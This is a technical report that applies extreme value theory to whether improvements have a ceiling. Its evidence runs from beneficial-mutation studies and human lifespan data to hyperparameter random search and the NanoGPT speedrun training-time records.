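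They also show that raising the threshold by d changes σ to σ + ξd but leaves ξ and the implied ceiling unchanged. In the example, a threshold of 3 percent lowers σ to 1.5 points, and the ceiling is still 3 + 1.5/0.25, or 9 percent. Researchers can therefore check a fit by repeating it at several thresholds. If the estimates of ξ drift as the threshold rises, the lower thresholds probably let in values from the body of the distribution, where the formula doesn't hold. But each increase in the threshold leaves fewer values to fit.

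### How many values the test needs

If α is above 2, the standard error of the estimated ξ is approximately (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of values above the threshold. We can work out the required sample size from this. If ξ is really zero, the standard error is 1/√k, so a two-sided test at the 5 percent level finds a ceiling when the estimate is below −1.96/√k. If ξ is really −1/α, the estimates scatter around −1/α with a standard error of (1 − 1/α)/√k. For 80 percent of them to fall below the cutoff, −1/α has to lie 0.84 of these standard errors below it. Solving for k gives

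$$k\approx(2.80\,\alpha-0.84)^2$$

| α | ξ | Values needed above the threshold | Total results, if the top tenth are above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.33 | 60 | 600 |
| 4 | −0.25 | 110 | 1,100 |
| 5 | −0.20 | 170 | 1,700 |
| 10 | −0.10 | 740 | 7,400 |
| 20 | −0.05 | 3,000 | 30,000 |

A one-sided test, which checks for a ceiling and ignores the possibility of a heavy tail, needs somewhat fewer values, about 80 when α is 4 and 580 when α is 10. For both tests, the number of values needed grows roughly with the square of α. Doubling the number of settings in a random search doubles α, so the test then needs about four times as many values.

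Estimating where the ceiling lies is harder than detecting that one exists, because the formula for the ceiling divides by ξ. If the confidence interval for ξ includes zero, the data are compatible with an exponential tail, so the ceiling has no upper confidence limit. The table uses the earlier example of the team with the 9 percent ceiling, in the case where the team's estimates are exactly right.

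| Speed-ups above 1% | 95% interval for ξ | Upper limit on the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | −0.52 to 0.02 | None |
| 50 | −0.46 to −0.04 | 48% |
| 100 | −0.40 to −0.10 | 20% |
| 500 | −0.32 to −0.18 | 12% |

These limits are calculated with σ fixed at its estimated value. Letting σ vary would lower the finite limits somewhat, but the first would still be infinite. With 50 speed-ups, the team can conclude that a ceiling probably exists, but it can't rule out a ceiling five times higher than its estimate.

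The formula for the standard error fails when α is 2 or less. Draws then land near the ceiling so often that the largest value estimates it more precisely than the formula implies, and the usual likelihood theory no longer applies. When α is below 1, the fit also fails, because the density rises without limit at the ceiling and the likelihood becomes infinite as the fitted ceiling moves down to the largest value. Beisel and colleagues avoid this by keeping ξ at or above −1.

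Ceilings with a small α are nevertheless the easiest to detect. In Beisel and colleagues' simulations, the test rejected the exponential distribution for 60 percent of samples of only 10 uniform values, where α is 1. Heavy tails were much harder to detect. With 10 values, the test rejected only 20 percent of samples when ξ was 1, which makes the tail so heavy that the average is infinite. For ξ between 0 and 0.8, it rejected about 5 percent, the same as for an exponential tail. A small sample that passes the test may therefore come from a distribution with a much heavier tail than the exponential.

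### An estimator that doesn't use ξ

The formula for the ceiling doesn't work for bounded distributions in the Gumbel domain, because their ξ is zero. Fraga Alves and Neves propose an estimator for them that avoids ξ altogether. It uses the best 2k results of a search. If X₍₁₎ is the best result, X₍₂₎ the second best and so on, the estimate is

$$\hat x^*=X_{(1)}+\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}a_i\left(X_{(k+1)}-X_{(k+1+i)}\right),\qquad a_i=\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{1}{k+i}\right)$$

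The weights aᵢ add up to 1, so the estimator takes the best result and adds a weighted average of the gaps between the (k+1)th result and those just below it. If these results are close together, the estimated ceiling is close to the best result. The estimate is never below the best result, as it sometimes was with earlier estimators.

The estimator improves only slightly on the best draw in Gnedenko's bounded example, where the shortfall shrinks logarithmically. After 1,000 draws, the best is on average about 12 percent of the range below the ceiling. With a k of 48, which Fraga Alves and Neves suggest for a similar distribution, the estimate is still about 10 percent below.

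The estimator also can't show whether a ceiling exists. If we apply it to exponential draws with a mean of 1, which have no upper limit, it adds about 0.35 to the best result, however long the search has run. It would therefore always give a finite ceiling, and the search would keep exceeding it.

Fraga Alves, Neves and Rosário (2017), in *A general estimator for the right endpoint*, extended the method to the Weibull domain and compared it with the generalized Pareto fit. They simulated 300 samples of 1,000 draws from distributions with a ceiling at 1:

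| Average error | α = 2 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best draw | 0.029 | 0.234 |
| Estimator without ξ | 0.014 | 0.171 |
| Generalized Pareto fit | 0.014 | 0.085 |

Both methods beat the best draw, and the generalized Pareto fit did better when α was 5. But these errors are for the best possible choice of how many top values to use, which could be found in the simulation because the true ceiling was known. Researchers with real data have to guess how many to use, and the generalized Pareto fit was very unstable with fewer than about 100 values.

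### Tests on beneficial mutations

Biologists have done the most careful tests of this kind, because theories of adaptation long assumed that the benefits of mutations follow an exponential distribution. A mutation's benefit is a step, because it adds to a particular ancestor's fitness.

Rokyta, Beisel and colleagues (2008), in *Beneficial Fitness Effects Are Not Exponential for Two Viruses*, tested two viruses that infect bacteria. They let 20 populations of the first, ID11, evolve until one beneficial mutation had spread through each, then sequenced the genomes and found nine different mutations. They measured each mutant's growth rate ten times. The second virus, φ6, needed a mutation to grow on a new host bacterium, and 40 trials yielded 16 usable mutations.

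Both experiments were likely to miss mutations with small benefits. Rokyta and colleagues therefore measured every gain from the weakest mutant they had found instead of from the ancestor. This removes one data point and leaves ξ unchanged. The test rejected the exponential distribution in favour of a ceiling for both viruses, with P = 0.006 for ID11 and P < 0.001 for φ6. It still did so when they measured from the second-weakest mutant.

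The estimates of ξ were close to −1, where the usual standard errors fail, so Rokyta and colleagues used another method. If the ceiling is known, averaging the logarithms of the gains' shortfalls from it, each as a share of the range, gives ξ directly. They used the best mutant's gain as a stand-in for the ceiling. For ID11, ξ was −1.06, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.64 to −0.57. For φ6, it was −1.00, with an interval from −1.83 to −0.63. Both intervals are compatible with an α of 1, so the gains could be uniform. But in their simulations, intervals from this method were unreliable when the true ξ was between −0.8 and −0.5, and the upper ends of both intervals fall in that region.

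With ξ at −1, the likelihood fit puts the ceiling exactly at the best mutant's score. The ID11 ancestor scored 3.65 on a logarithmic growth scale and its nine mutants scored between 4.06 and 5.08, so the fitted ceiling is 5.08. If the gains are uniformly distributed, the true ceiling should be above the best score by about an eighth of the mutants' range, at roughly 5.2. These results therefore suggest that no single mutation could have helped the virus much more than the best one did.

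This limit applies to single steps, and further mutations could still raise the level. A follow-up study, *Epistasis between Beneficial Mutations and the Phenotype-to-Fitness Map for a ssDNA Virus* (Rokyta, Joyce and colleagues, 2011), combined the nine ID11 mutations in 18 of the 36 possible pairs. Every tested pair had a smaller effect than the sum of its two mutations' separate effects. The improvements in this virus therefore overlapped, as they did when Gundlach and colleagues combined several innovations in a small transformer.

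The result for φ6 also depends on the scale. Rokyta and colleagues analysed the logarithm of the number of viruses, which they consider the right measure of fitness for continuous growth. On that scale, the 16 mutations show a clear ceiling. If we convert the published values back to raw counts, the best mutant produced about 107 times as many viruses as the weakest, and the gains look roughly exponential. Their standard deviation is within about 10 percent of their mean, and the two are equal under an exponential distribution.

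### The answer changes with the drug dose

In *The Distribution of Fitness Effects of Beneficial Mutations in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, MacLean and Buckling (2009) ran the same test on bacteria that had become resistant to the antibiotic rifampicin. They grew 480 cultures without the drug so that resistant mutants could arise without competing in its presence. They then exposed samples to a high dose and took one surviving colony from each of 80 cultures. Sequencing showed 15 different mutations, and the researchers measured how fast each mutant grew at four doses of the drug.

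| Dose, mg per litre | Growth of the original strain, relative to no drug | Mutations that helped | P value for an exponential distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 9 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 70% | 9 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 38% | 14 | 0.04 |
| 64 | 0.1% | 15 | 0.009 |

The exponential distribution fits at low doses of rifampicin but not at high ones. MacLean and Buckling attribute this to a change in what determines a mutant's growth. Resistance usually slows growth a little. At a low dose, a mutant's growth depends mostly on the size of this slowdown, which follows a roughly normal distribution across mutants, and only the few that are slowed least outgrow the original strain. At a high dose, growth depends mostly on resistance. Rifampicin is a rigid molecule that fits into a small pocket of the enzyme it blocks, and most changes to the pocket keep it out. Most of the 15 mutations therefore had large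 effects, whereas an exponential distribution has many small gains and few large ones.

They checked this with sorangicin, an antibiotic that binds to the same pocket but is more flexible. Many of the mutations that helped a lot against rifampicin helped only a little against sorangicin, and the test no longer rejected the exponential distribution (P = 0.09, with nine mutations).

Two weaknesses in the method could also contribute to the difference between doses. At 64 mg per litre the original strain hardly grows, so almost any resistant mutant beats it. The threshold is then too low for extreme value theory to predict how the values above it are distributed. At the low doses the sample is small. Beisel and colleagues' simulations imply that, with ten values, the test would fail to detect even a uniform distribution about 40 percent of the time, so passing it with nine values is weak evidence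 for an exponential tail.

In *Quantifying the Evolutionary Constraints and Potential of Hepatitis C Virus NS5A Protein*, Dai, Du and colleagues (2021) measured 1,565 single changes to a hepatitis C virus protein and saw a similar effect of dose on a much larger scale. As they raised the dose of an antiviral drug that targets the protein, more changes helped and the benefits grew larger. Without a drug, only 37 changes helped, so even a near-complete survey of the possible changes to a stretch of protein can leave few values for the test. With 37 values, the test reliably detects a ceiling only if α is below about 2.5.

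### A heavy tail in an antibiotic resistance enzyme

In *Quantifying the Adaptive Potential of an Antibiotic Resistance Enzyme*, Schenk, Szendro and colleagues (2012) found evidence against a ceiling. They studied TEM-1, an enzyme that breaks down several antibiotics but has little effect on cefotaxime. They introduced random mutations into its gene, collected 864 resistant colonies of *E. coli* and sequenced 310 of them. They found 48 different single mutations that increased resistance, out of an estimated total of at least 87.

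Schenk and colleagues measured resistance as the concentration of cefotaxime at which only one cell in 10,000 still formed a colony. This was 0.052 micrograms per millilitre for the original enzyme and between 0.055 and 1.41 for the mutants, so the best mutation raised resistance 27-fold. The estimates of ξ were mostly between 0.5 and 1, which means a heavy tail with no ceiling. The estimates stayed roughly constant as they narrowed the sample from all 48 mutations to the best 20. The best mutant was far more resistant than the rest, and without it ξ was lower but still positive.

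Schenk and colleagues also converted survival into fitness, a measure with a known ceiling. A cell can at most divide into two, so with a fixed generation time no mutant can have more than twice the fitness of a strain that just maintains its numbers. At the lowest dose, many mutants came close to this limit, and the estimated ξ was negative, though not significantly. At twice that dose and above, ξ was significantly positive.

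At higher doses, the test found a significantly heavy tail even though the fitness measure had the same ceiling at every dose. Most mutants were too far below the ceiling for it to affect the fit. A significantly heavy tail therefore doesn't rule out a ceiling, because the test measures only how quickly results thin out over the range that the sample covers.

The studies may disagree partly because TEM-1 was nearly useless against cefotaxime, so one well-placed change could make a huge difference, whereas ID11 was already growing well. This can't be the whole explanation, since φ6 also gained a new ability and its gains appeared to have a ceiling. Another possible reason is that Schenk and colleagues analysed resistance in raw concentrations, while Rokyta and colleagues used logarithms, which shorten a long tail. To compare the two results fairly, we'd need to run both tests on both scales.

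### The maximum human lifespan

Larger samples don't always settle the question. Fraga Alves and colleagues analysed the ages of 1,272 women who died between 1986 and 2012 at 110 or older. A generalized Pareto fit to all of them gives a ξ of −0.061 and a maximum lifespan of 135 years. Raising the threshold to 111, 112 and 113 years changes the estimated maximum to 131, 142 and 191 years. At 114, which leaves 82 women, ξ is positive and the fitted distribution has no maximum. The estimates vary so much because their standard errors are large. Even with all 1,272 women, the standard error formula gives an upper confidence limit on the maximum of around 270 years. A ξ of −0.061 corresponds to an α of about 16, and distinguishing it reliably from zero would take a sample of about 2,000 women.

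The tests also gave conflicting results. Fraga Alves and colleagues used three to compare an exponential-type tail with a Weibull-type ceiling, and only one favoured the ceiling. They conclude that a limit probably exists and put it below 133 years with 95 percent confidence, but the method behind that figure assumes a limit exists. They also cite Kaufmann and Reiss's 2007 analysis of West German deaths, which estimated a maximum lifespan of 122 years, the age that the record holder Jeanne Calment reached. Kaufmann and Reiss nevertheless thought their data were compatible with no limit.

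### What would bias the test on AI data

The biologists could measure every mutant against the same ancestor under the same conditions. AI researchers measure improvements against different baselines, using different model sizes and benchmarks, and they choose which results to publish.

Small gains are the most likely to go unpublished. If researchers published every gain above some size and none below it, we could correct for the missing gains by measuring each gain from the smallest published one, as Rokyta and colleagues did with mutations. Beisel and colleagues found that without this correction, the test wrongly rejects an exponential distribution far more often than 5 percent of the time. But the chance of publication probably rises gradually with the size of the gain, so there is probably no clean cutoff. If gains are exponentially distributed and the chance of publication is proportional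 to the gain, the standard deviation of the published gains is 71 percent of their mean, the same as under a bounded distribution with an α of 2. A small sample of published gains could therefore easily suggest a ceiling that doesn't exist.

Reporting only the best of several variants has a similar effect. If each published gain is the best of ten exponential draws, the standard deviation is only about 42 percent of the mean. Companies may also keep their most valuable improvements secret, which removes the values that would show there is no ceiling. Raising the threshold can reduce all of these biases except the last, but it requires a larger sample.

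Mixing sources usually has the opposite effect, and can hide a real ceiling. If gains are exponentially distributed at every laboratory, but some laboratories work on problems where the typical gain is larger, the pooled gains have a heavier tail than those of any one laboratory. For example, if the reciprocal of the average gain varies across laboratories according to a gamma distribution with shape 4, the pooled gains have ξ = 1/4.

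Beisel and colleagues combine experiments by fitting σ and ξ separately for each one and adding up the test statistics. Each experiment uses up three data points, one for the threshold and two for the estimates, so ten experiments with ten mutations each provide about as much information as one experiment with 73. Using this method for AI would mean grouping improvements by model size, baseline and unit, and many groups would probably be too small to use.

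Large, independent advances in AI are also rare. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that transformers and the Chinchilla scaling rule account for most algorithmic progress, so whether the tail looks heavy depends largely on these two. Schenk and colleagues would still have 47 mutants without their best one, but removing the transformer would completely change a list of major AI innovations. Variants of one idea add little to the sample because they aren't independent draws. The biologists counted each mutation once, however many populations it appeared in, but there is no equally clear rule for when two training methods are the same.

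A complete log of experiments from one laboratory would avoid most of these problems, and AI agents could produce one quickly. The roughly 20 improvements that Karpathy's agent found among 700 changes don't share a baseline, because it built each one on the last. If it had tested every change against the original script and kept finding improvements at the same rate, it would have needed about 3,900 changes, or 11 days, to find 110 improvements. That sample would be large enough to detect a ceiling with an α of 4 on how much a single change can improve the script, if random variation between training runs is small compared with the gains.

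## Does tuning a neural network run into a measurable ceiling?

Developers tune a neural network by training it many times with different settings and keeping the best result. If they choose the settings at random and record every run, they get a complete log of independent draws from one distribution, which most AI data don't provide.

### Random search

Training adjusts a network's weights automatically, but people have to choose some settings, called hyperparameters, beforehand. These include the learning rate, the batch size (how many examples the network processes before each adjustment) and the weight decay (a steady pull on the weights towards zero). People can search for good settings with a grid search, which tries every combination of a few chosen values for each hyperparameter, or a random search, which picks a random value for every hyperparameter in each run.

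Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, found that random search matched or beat grid search in a small fraction of the computing time. On most datasets only a few hyperparameters mattered much, though which ones mattered differed between datasets. A grid wastes most of its runs when few hyperparameters matter. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives an example with six hyperparameters and 60 runs. A grid can try only about two values of each hyperparameter, while a random search tries 60 values of each, including the one or two hyperparameters that matter.

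Random search also did fairly well against experts. Bergstra and Bengio tuned networks with 32 hyperparameters on seven datasets. Random search matched a careful mix of manual and grid search on four datasets, did better on one and did worse on two.

### Why α is half the number of hyperparameters that matter

The ceiling here is the lowest average loss that any settings in the search space can reach. Suppose only one hyperparameter matters, and its best value lies inside the search range. If the loss is smooth, then near the best value it rises with the square of the distance from that value. A run therefore comes within s of the best loss if its setting is within a distance proportional to √s of the best setting. The chance of this is proportional to √s, so the tail index α is 1/2.

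With two hyperparameters, the settings within s of the best loss fill an ellipse. Its length and width are both proportional to √s, so its area is proportional to s and α is 1. The same argument works for any number γ of hyperparameters. Near the best settings, the loss L is approximately

$$L\approx L^*+\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{\gamma}\lambda_i u_i^2$$

where L* is the best loss, the uᵢ are distances from the best settings along γ perpendicular directions, and λᵢ is the curvature of the loss in direction i. The settings with a loss within s of L* fill an ellipsoid whose half-axes are √(2s/λᵢ). If V is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in γ dimensions, the ellipsoid's volume is

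$$V\prod_{i=1}^{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2s}{\lambda_i}}\;\propto\; s^{\gamma/2}$$

The search density is roughly constant over such a small region, so the chance of landing in it is also proportional to s^(γ/2), which gives α = γ/2. The curvatures affect only the constant. Quadrupling one of them halves the region's volume, which has the same effect as halving the number of runs.

If the loss is flat in some direction, that direction drops out of the sum. γ is therefore the effective number of hyperparameters, which can be much smaller than the number people vary. For example, if the loss depended only on the ratio of the learning rate to the batch size, the two would count as one hyperparameter.

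Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, prove this result for a smooth loss with a single best point inside the search space. Several equally good points would give the same α, because the volumes of their ellipsoids add up. De Carvalho (2011), in *Confidence intervals for the minimum of a function using extreme value statistics*, traces the rule to Laurens de Haan in 1981. The search doesn't have to be uniform, since *On the Theoretical Capacity of Evolution Strategies to Statistically Learn the Landscape Hessian* (2016) derives the same index for the sum of squares of normally distributed values.

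The rule changes if the best settings lie at the edge of the search space. In *Performance of global random search algorithms for large dimensions*, Pepelyshev, Zhigljavsky and Žilinskas (2018) give an α equal to the number of dimensions, rather than half of it, when the best allowed value of every hyperparameter is at the end of its range and the loss is still sloping there in every direction. The loss then rises linearly from that corner, so the sides of the region within s of the best loss are proportional to s instead of √s. Search ranges that are too narrow can therefore worsen the best available result and slow the approach to it.

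### Three sets of 1,024 training runs

Lourie and colleagues tested the theory by training 1,024 randomly chosen configurations in each of three settings. They fitted the power law, with an added term for random variation between runs, to the better runs in each setting. In this report α is still the tail index, which is γ/2 in their notation; they use α for the best loss.

| Model and task | Hyperparameters varied | Share of runs the fit covers |
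|---|---|---|
| Llama 33M, a small language model trained on web text | 6 | 44% |
| DeBERTaV3, a language model adapted to judge whether one sentence follows from another | 5 | 57% |
| ResNet18, an image classifier | 8 | 34% |

The fitted curve stayed within the data's 95 percent confidence bands in all three settings. The fit also covers a large share of random runs. Even for ResNet18, the better of two random runs is more likely than not to fall in the region it covers. This matters because the derivation only guarantees a power law very close to the best settings, and that region could have been too small for any real search to reach. The search ranges were also wide, with the language model's learning rate, for example, varying by a factor of 10,000.

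The effective number of hyperparameters, γ, was small. Lourie and colleagues also varied seven hyperparameters in three image classifiers, with about 500 runs for each: ResNet18, the older AlexNet and the newer ConvNext Tiny. They estimated that γ was 2 for all three. That makes α 1, so doubling the number of runs halves the shortfall. If all seven hyperparameters had mattered, α would have been 3.5, and halving the shortfall would have taken 11 times as many runs. For DeBERTaV3 and its predecessor, γ was 1 and α was 1/2. Because γ was the same for the different architectures within each group, it may depend more on which hyperparameters people vary than on the network.

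A ceiling is easy to detect when α is this small, as the simulations with samples of ten uniform values showed. The fits estimate where the ceiling lies and how quickly a search approaches it, but they don't test whether it exists, because every curve in the fitted family has a ceiling before the random variation is added. Some limit had to exist anyway, since an error rate can't fall below zero.

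To test how much can be learned from a small search, Lourie and colleagues then picked 48 runs at random from each set of 1,024, fitted the curve to the better ones, and extrapolated how the best result would improve with more runs. Confidence bands from a standard method that assumes no particular curve became uninformative after eight runs. The bands from the fitted curve remained useful beyond 48 runs, and they contained the true curve wherever the standard method's bands did. The central estimates improved little, because an unrepresentative sample skews both methods' estimates. The bands also had a confidence level of only 80 percent, so all three bands would contain the true curve only about half the time.

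Such extrapolations can show whether a new method is better or has only had more tuning. Suppose two methods have the same ceiling, the same range of results and an α of 1. If developers give the old method 10 runs and the new one 100, the best result falls short of the ceiling by an average of 9 percent of the range for the old method and 1 percent for the new one. The new method then appears better by 8 percent of the range only because it had more runs.

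If α is known in advance, the two best results are enough to give a rough confidence interval for the ceiling. In the method that de Carvalho describes, the interval extends below the lowest loss by a multiple of the gap between the two lowest losses. If these are 3.00 and 3.01, the 95 percent interval for the best possible loss reaches down to 2.91 when α is 1/2, 2.81 when α is 1 and 2.03 when α is 5. According to Pepelyshev and colleagues, having to estimate α multiplies the mean squared error of the estimated ceiling by at least (α − 1)² in large samples, or at least 16 when α is 5.

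### Luck with random seeds

Two runs with identical hyperparameters usually end with slightly different scores, because each network starts from random weights and sees the training data in a random order. A number called the random seed determines both. The ceiling limits the average score over many seeds, so a single lucky run can score above it.

To measure this luck, Lourie and colleagues retrained eight ResNet18 configurations 128 times each, ranging from a bad one to the best in the search. The error rates closely followed a normal distribution for every configuration except the worst. The standard deviation was larger for bad configurations but leveled off at about 0.12 percentage points for the better ones.

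A normal distribution has no upper limit, so if the seed noise is normal, the observed scores have no ceiling, even though the average score of every configuration does. Accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, so its noise can't be exactly normal, but the normal distribution is a good approximation when the scores are far from that limit.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) mislabels the noisy case as a heavy-tail regime. The sum of a bounded quantity and normal noise has a thin tail, like the noise itself, so the observed scores are in the Gumbel domain, not the heavy-tailed Fréchet domain.

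The noise matters more as the number of runs grows. Suppose the average accuracies of random configurations are spread evenly over the 50 points below the ceiling, and the seed noise has a standard deviation of 0.12 points. About one run in 1,000 then scores above the ceiling by luck, and the best of 1,024 runs has a 62 percent chance of doing so. After 100,000 runs, the best observed score would typically be about 0.3 points above the ceiling. If that configuration were retrained with new seeds, its average score would fall back below the ceiling.

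The test biologists use to look for a ceiling on mutations could therefore miss one in a very large hyperparameter search, because the top scores would mostly reflect the noise. The interval based on the two best results is even more vulnerable, since seed noise alone can produce the gap between them. Estimating the noise together with the power law, as Lourie and colleagues do, reduces this problem. Retraining the best few configurations several times and comparing their averages is simpler.

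### Larger models are easier to tune

Lourie and colleagues (2026) searched seven hyperparameters for language models of seven sizes, from 4 million to 268 million parameters. They trained 3,814 configurations, including 826 to 934 at each of the four smallest sizes but only 64 at the largest. Every run used the same random seeds, which removes much of the random variation between runs but makes the best loss depend on those seeds. They measured loss in bits per character, which allows comparisons between models that split text into tokens differently.

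Good settings were more common in larger models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss for that size, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. If a share p of the search space is good enough, a random search needs ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) runs for a 95 percent chance of finding a good enough configuration. This formula, which *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) also uses, gives 37 runs for the smaller model and 10 for the larger one.

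The effective number of hyperparameters also fell as models grew, eventually reaching one. Training on more data affected it less. To show how much this drop helps, Lourie and colleagues ask how many runs would get as close to the best loss as 100 runs do when γ is 2, assuming that the best loss and the range of results don't change.

If the range has width W, 100 runs with γ = 2 leave an average shortfall of about W/100. With γ = 1, the average shortfall after M runs is about 2W/M², so matching W/100 takes √200, or about 14, runs. With γ = 3, the average shortfall is about 0.903W/M^(2/3), so matching W/100 takes 90.3^(3/2), or about 858, runs. The last two rows of the table extend the calculation to more hyperparameters.

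| Effective hyperparameters γ | Tail index α | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 14 |
| 2 | 1 | 100 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 858 |
| 4 | 2 | 7,900 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 6.9 million |

Random search works because most of the seven hyperparameters hardly matter near the best settings. If all seven had mattered separately, it would have had little chance of finding those settings.

The fall in γ is less certain than the rise in the share of good settings. The fitting procedure didn't allow values below 1, so an estimate of 1 means only that γ hit the lower limit. The true α could be below 1/2 if the loss near the best settings is flatter than a quadratic. The fits used only the best 7 or 8 percent of runs for the smallest models, and up to half of the 64 runs, or at most 32, for the largest.

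The two studies also differ in how much of the search space follows the power law. The fit covered 44 percent of runs for the 33-million-parameter model in 2025, but at most 12 percent for the 34-million-parameter model in 2026. The search ranges and training methods differed, and the researchers chose the cutoffs themselves. The share of configurations within 0.1 bits per character doesn't depend on any fit. At 134 million parameters it was estimated from only 128 runs, but the margin of error of about eight percentage points is much smaller than the increase in that share.

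Each model size has its own best loss, and thorough tuning makes it predictable. Lourie and colleagues fitted a scaling law to the best losses of models with up to 34 million parameters. It predicted the best losses at 268 million parameters with a typical error of about 0.004 bits per character. The law was accurate when they searched 256 configurations per size, and visible but imprecise with 64. With 16 or fewer, they couldn't estimate it reliably.

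The irreducible loss, which is the floor of the whole scaling curve, is much harder to measure. When Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit with separate samples of 128 runs at each of the four smallest model sizes, their estimates of it varied widely. An extensive search can therefore find the best loss at one model size quite precisely while the irreducible loss remains unknown, as it is for OpenAI's loss record.

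### Which ceiling does the search measure?

A random search can miss the best settings in its search space if they occupy a very small region. de Carvalho tested random search on the Easom function, a nearly flat surface with one narrow dip that is 1 unit deep. After 10,000 draws, the lowest point found was on average only 0.33 units deep. If a much better region occupied 0.1 percent of a hyperparameter search space, 1,024 random runs would have a 36 percent chance of missing it. The fitted ceiling would then describe only the regions the search had sampled.

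The power law can also fail when many hyperparameters matter. Noonan and Zhigljavsky (2022), in *Improving exploration strategies in large dimensions*, show that in ten or more dimensions, random search approaches the optimum much more slowly than the standard formula predicts. The formula assumes that the region around the best settings lies fully inside the search space. With ten hyperparameters that each range from 0 to 1, a ball around the best settings that should catch one draw in 1,000 has a radius of 0.46, so it fits inside the space only if the best settings are almost exactly in the middle. Otherwise part of the ball is outside, and fewer draws land in it. As a rough guide, the number of draws should be far larger than 2 to the power of the number of dimensions, which is about 1,000 for ten dimensions and a million for twenty. The networks in both studies by Lourie and colleagues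 have a γ of 1 or 2, so they easily meet this condition.

Developers rarely search purely at random. They adjust the ranges after seeing early results, or use software that concentrates on promising settings. Such a search has the same ceiling, but the gap to it can shrink faster than n^(−1/α), so the best result after n runs can be better than the random-search formula predicts.

Changing the architecture changes the ceiling. Lourie and colleagues compared two versions of the transformer that differ in where they place the normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network at a steady scale. The version with these layers after each block was harder to tune, and many of its configurations clustered around a loss well above the best it reached. After a short search, a researcher could easily mistake that cluster for the limit. Over the sizes they tested, the version with the layers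 before each block achieved lower losses for the same compute.

The ceiling also depends on the training budget. In the 2025 search, ConvNext Tiny's best accuracy after 512 runs was 74.9 percent. With an α of 1, that many runs should leave a shortfall of well under a percentage point, apart from seed noise, so the search had probably come close to its ceiling. Yet ConvNext's developers had reached 82.1 percent with the same network. Lourie and colleagues attribute the gap to their own training recipe, which they had designed for the smaller ResNet18 and which was too short for ConvNext. A developer could therefore gain about seven points at once by training for longer than the search space allowed, although further tuning within that space would have added almost nothing.

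## Do record series in AI show convergence to a ceiling?

The search space stayed fixed in the hyperparameter searches, but in an open contest people can change almost anything about the method, and each record starts from the one before. The NanoGPT speedrun is the best-documented contest of this kind in AI, with more than 90 records since May 2024.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) describes a contest to train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its loss on held-out web text is at most 3.28. The fastest method holds the record. The target is the loss that Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, reached in 45 minutes. Contestants may change the architecture, optimizer or batch size, but not the stream of text. Because the loss varies from run to run, they must submit enough runs to show that the average meets the target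 at a significance level of 0.01.

By March 2026, 77 records had cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup, so each record was on average about 1.05 times as fast as the last. The largest single speedup in Jordan's table is 1.47-fold, from October 2024, when two contributors modernised several parts of the architecture at once and cut the time from 22.3 minutes to 15.2. Two other speedups exceed 1.4-fold. One came from tuning the learning rate and changing how the network encodes word order, and the other from adopting FlexAttention, a newly released tool in the software library PyTorch.

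Much of the gain came from catching up with existing research. Ideas taken directly from papers or libraries account for a factor of about 6.7, adapted ideas for a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented during the contest for a factor of 1.6. Changes that needed little or moderate expertise account for about 21 of the 31-fold gain. Both splits depend on judgements about which idea mattered most in each record.

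Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, lists the later records up to October 2026. Joining the two lists and continuing Jordan's numbering gives 93 records:

| Records | Time before and after | Average speed-up per record |
|---|---|---|
| 2–11 | 45 to 7.2 minutes | 20% |
| 12–21 | 7.2 to 2.93 minutes | 9.4% |
| 22–49 | 180.8 to 128.8 seconds | 1.2% |
| 50–77 | 128.8 to 86.1 seconds | 1.4% |
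| 78–91 | 86.1 to 67.6 seconds | 1.7% |
| 92 | 67.6 to 39.9 seconds | 69% |
| 93 | 39.9 to 6.7 seconds | 495% |

The third row starts slightly above the end of the second because the organisers changed the timing rules after record 21. Independent draws below a fixed ceiling give speed-ups that shrink geometrically, and the first three rows somewhat fit that pattern. But after about record 49 the speed-ups stopped shrinking, and the last two were the largest of all.

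Measured in seconds, the improvements kept shrinking for longer. The average record saved 227 seconds in the first row, 26 in the second, and 1.9, 1.5 and 1.3 in the next three. Records 92 and 93 also break this pattern, saving 28 and 33 seconds.

### The plateau at three minutes

Record 21, set in January 2025, took just under three minutes, after a 15-fold gain in eight months. Only three more records came before mid-July, and together they cut the time by 1.5 percent. This slowdown could easily have suggested that the contest was close to its limit.

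Someone could have estimated a limit by assuming that the steps would keep shrinking geometrically. Measured in seconds, the second ten improvements saved 11 percent as much as the first ten. If every further ten saved 11 percent as much as the ten before, the time would level off at about 145 seconds. On a logarithmic scale, the second ten improvements were 49 percent as large as the first ten, and the same assumption gives a floor of about 75 seconds.

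Both estimated floors were too high. Contestants passed the first by about October 2025 and the second in 2026. Between July 2025 and March 2026, they cut the time from 178 seconds to 86.1, almost entirely through small changes. The largest single cut in that period was 5.3 percent, from a table that gives the network extra information about each pair of neighbouring tokens.

The small steps, records 22 to 91, provide a larger sample of 70 improvements, half of which cut the time by 1 percent or less. If we measure each cut from the smallest one, as the biologists did with mutations, the mean is 1.2 percentage points and the standard deviation is 1.3. The two would be equal under an exponential distribution, so these cuts show no sign of a ceiling on step size.

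They also don't predict the next improvement. Under an exponential distribution with that mean, the chance of a cut as large as record 92's 41 percent is below one in 100 trillion. Even with an extreme value index ξ of 1/4, near the upper end of what 70 values would allow, the chance is about one in 24,000. Record 92 probably came from a different distribution. A fit to past steps can't detect such a change in advance, however many steps it includes.

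### From 67 seconds to seven

Record 92 combined at least six changes. They included a less compute-intensive way of calculating the loss early in training, lower-precision arithmetic, a new set of optimizers and a table with 84.6 million rows for short sequences of tokens. If the six had contributed equally, each would have made training about 9 percent faster, slightly more than any of the previous 70 records did. A record that combines several changes is a poor proxy for a single draw, because it can look like a jump even when no single change is unusually large.

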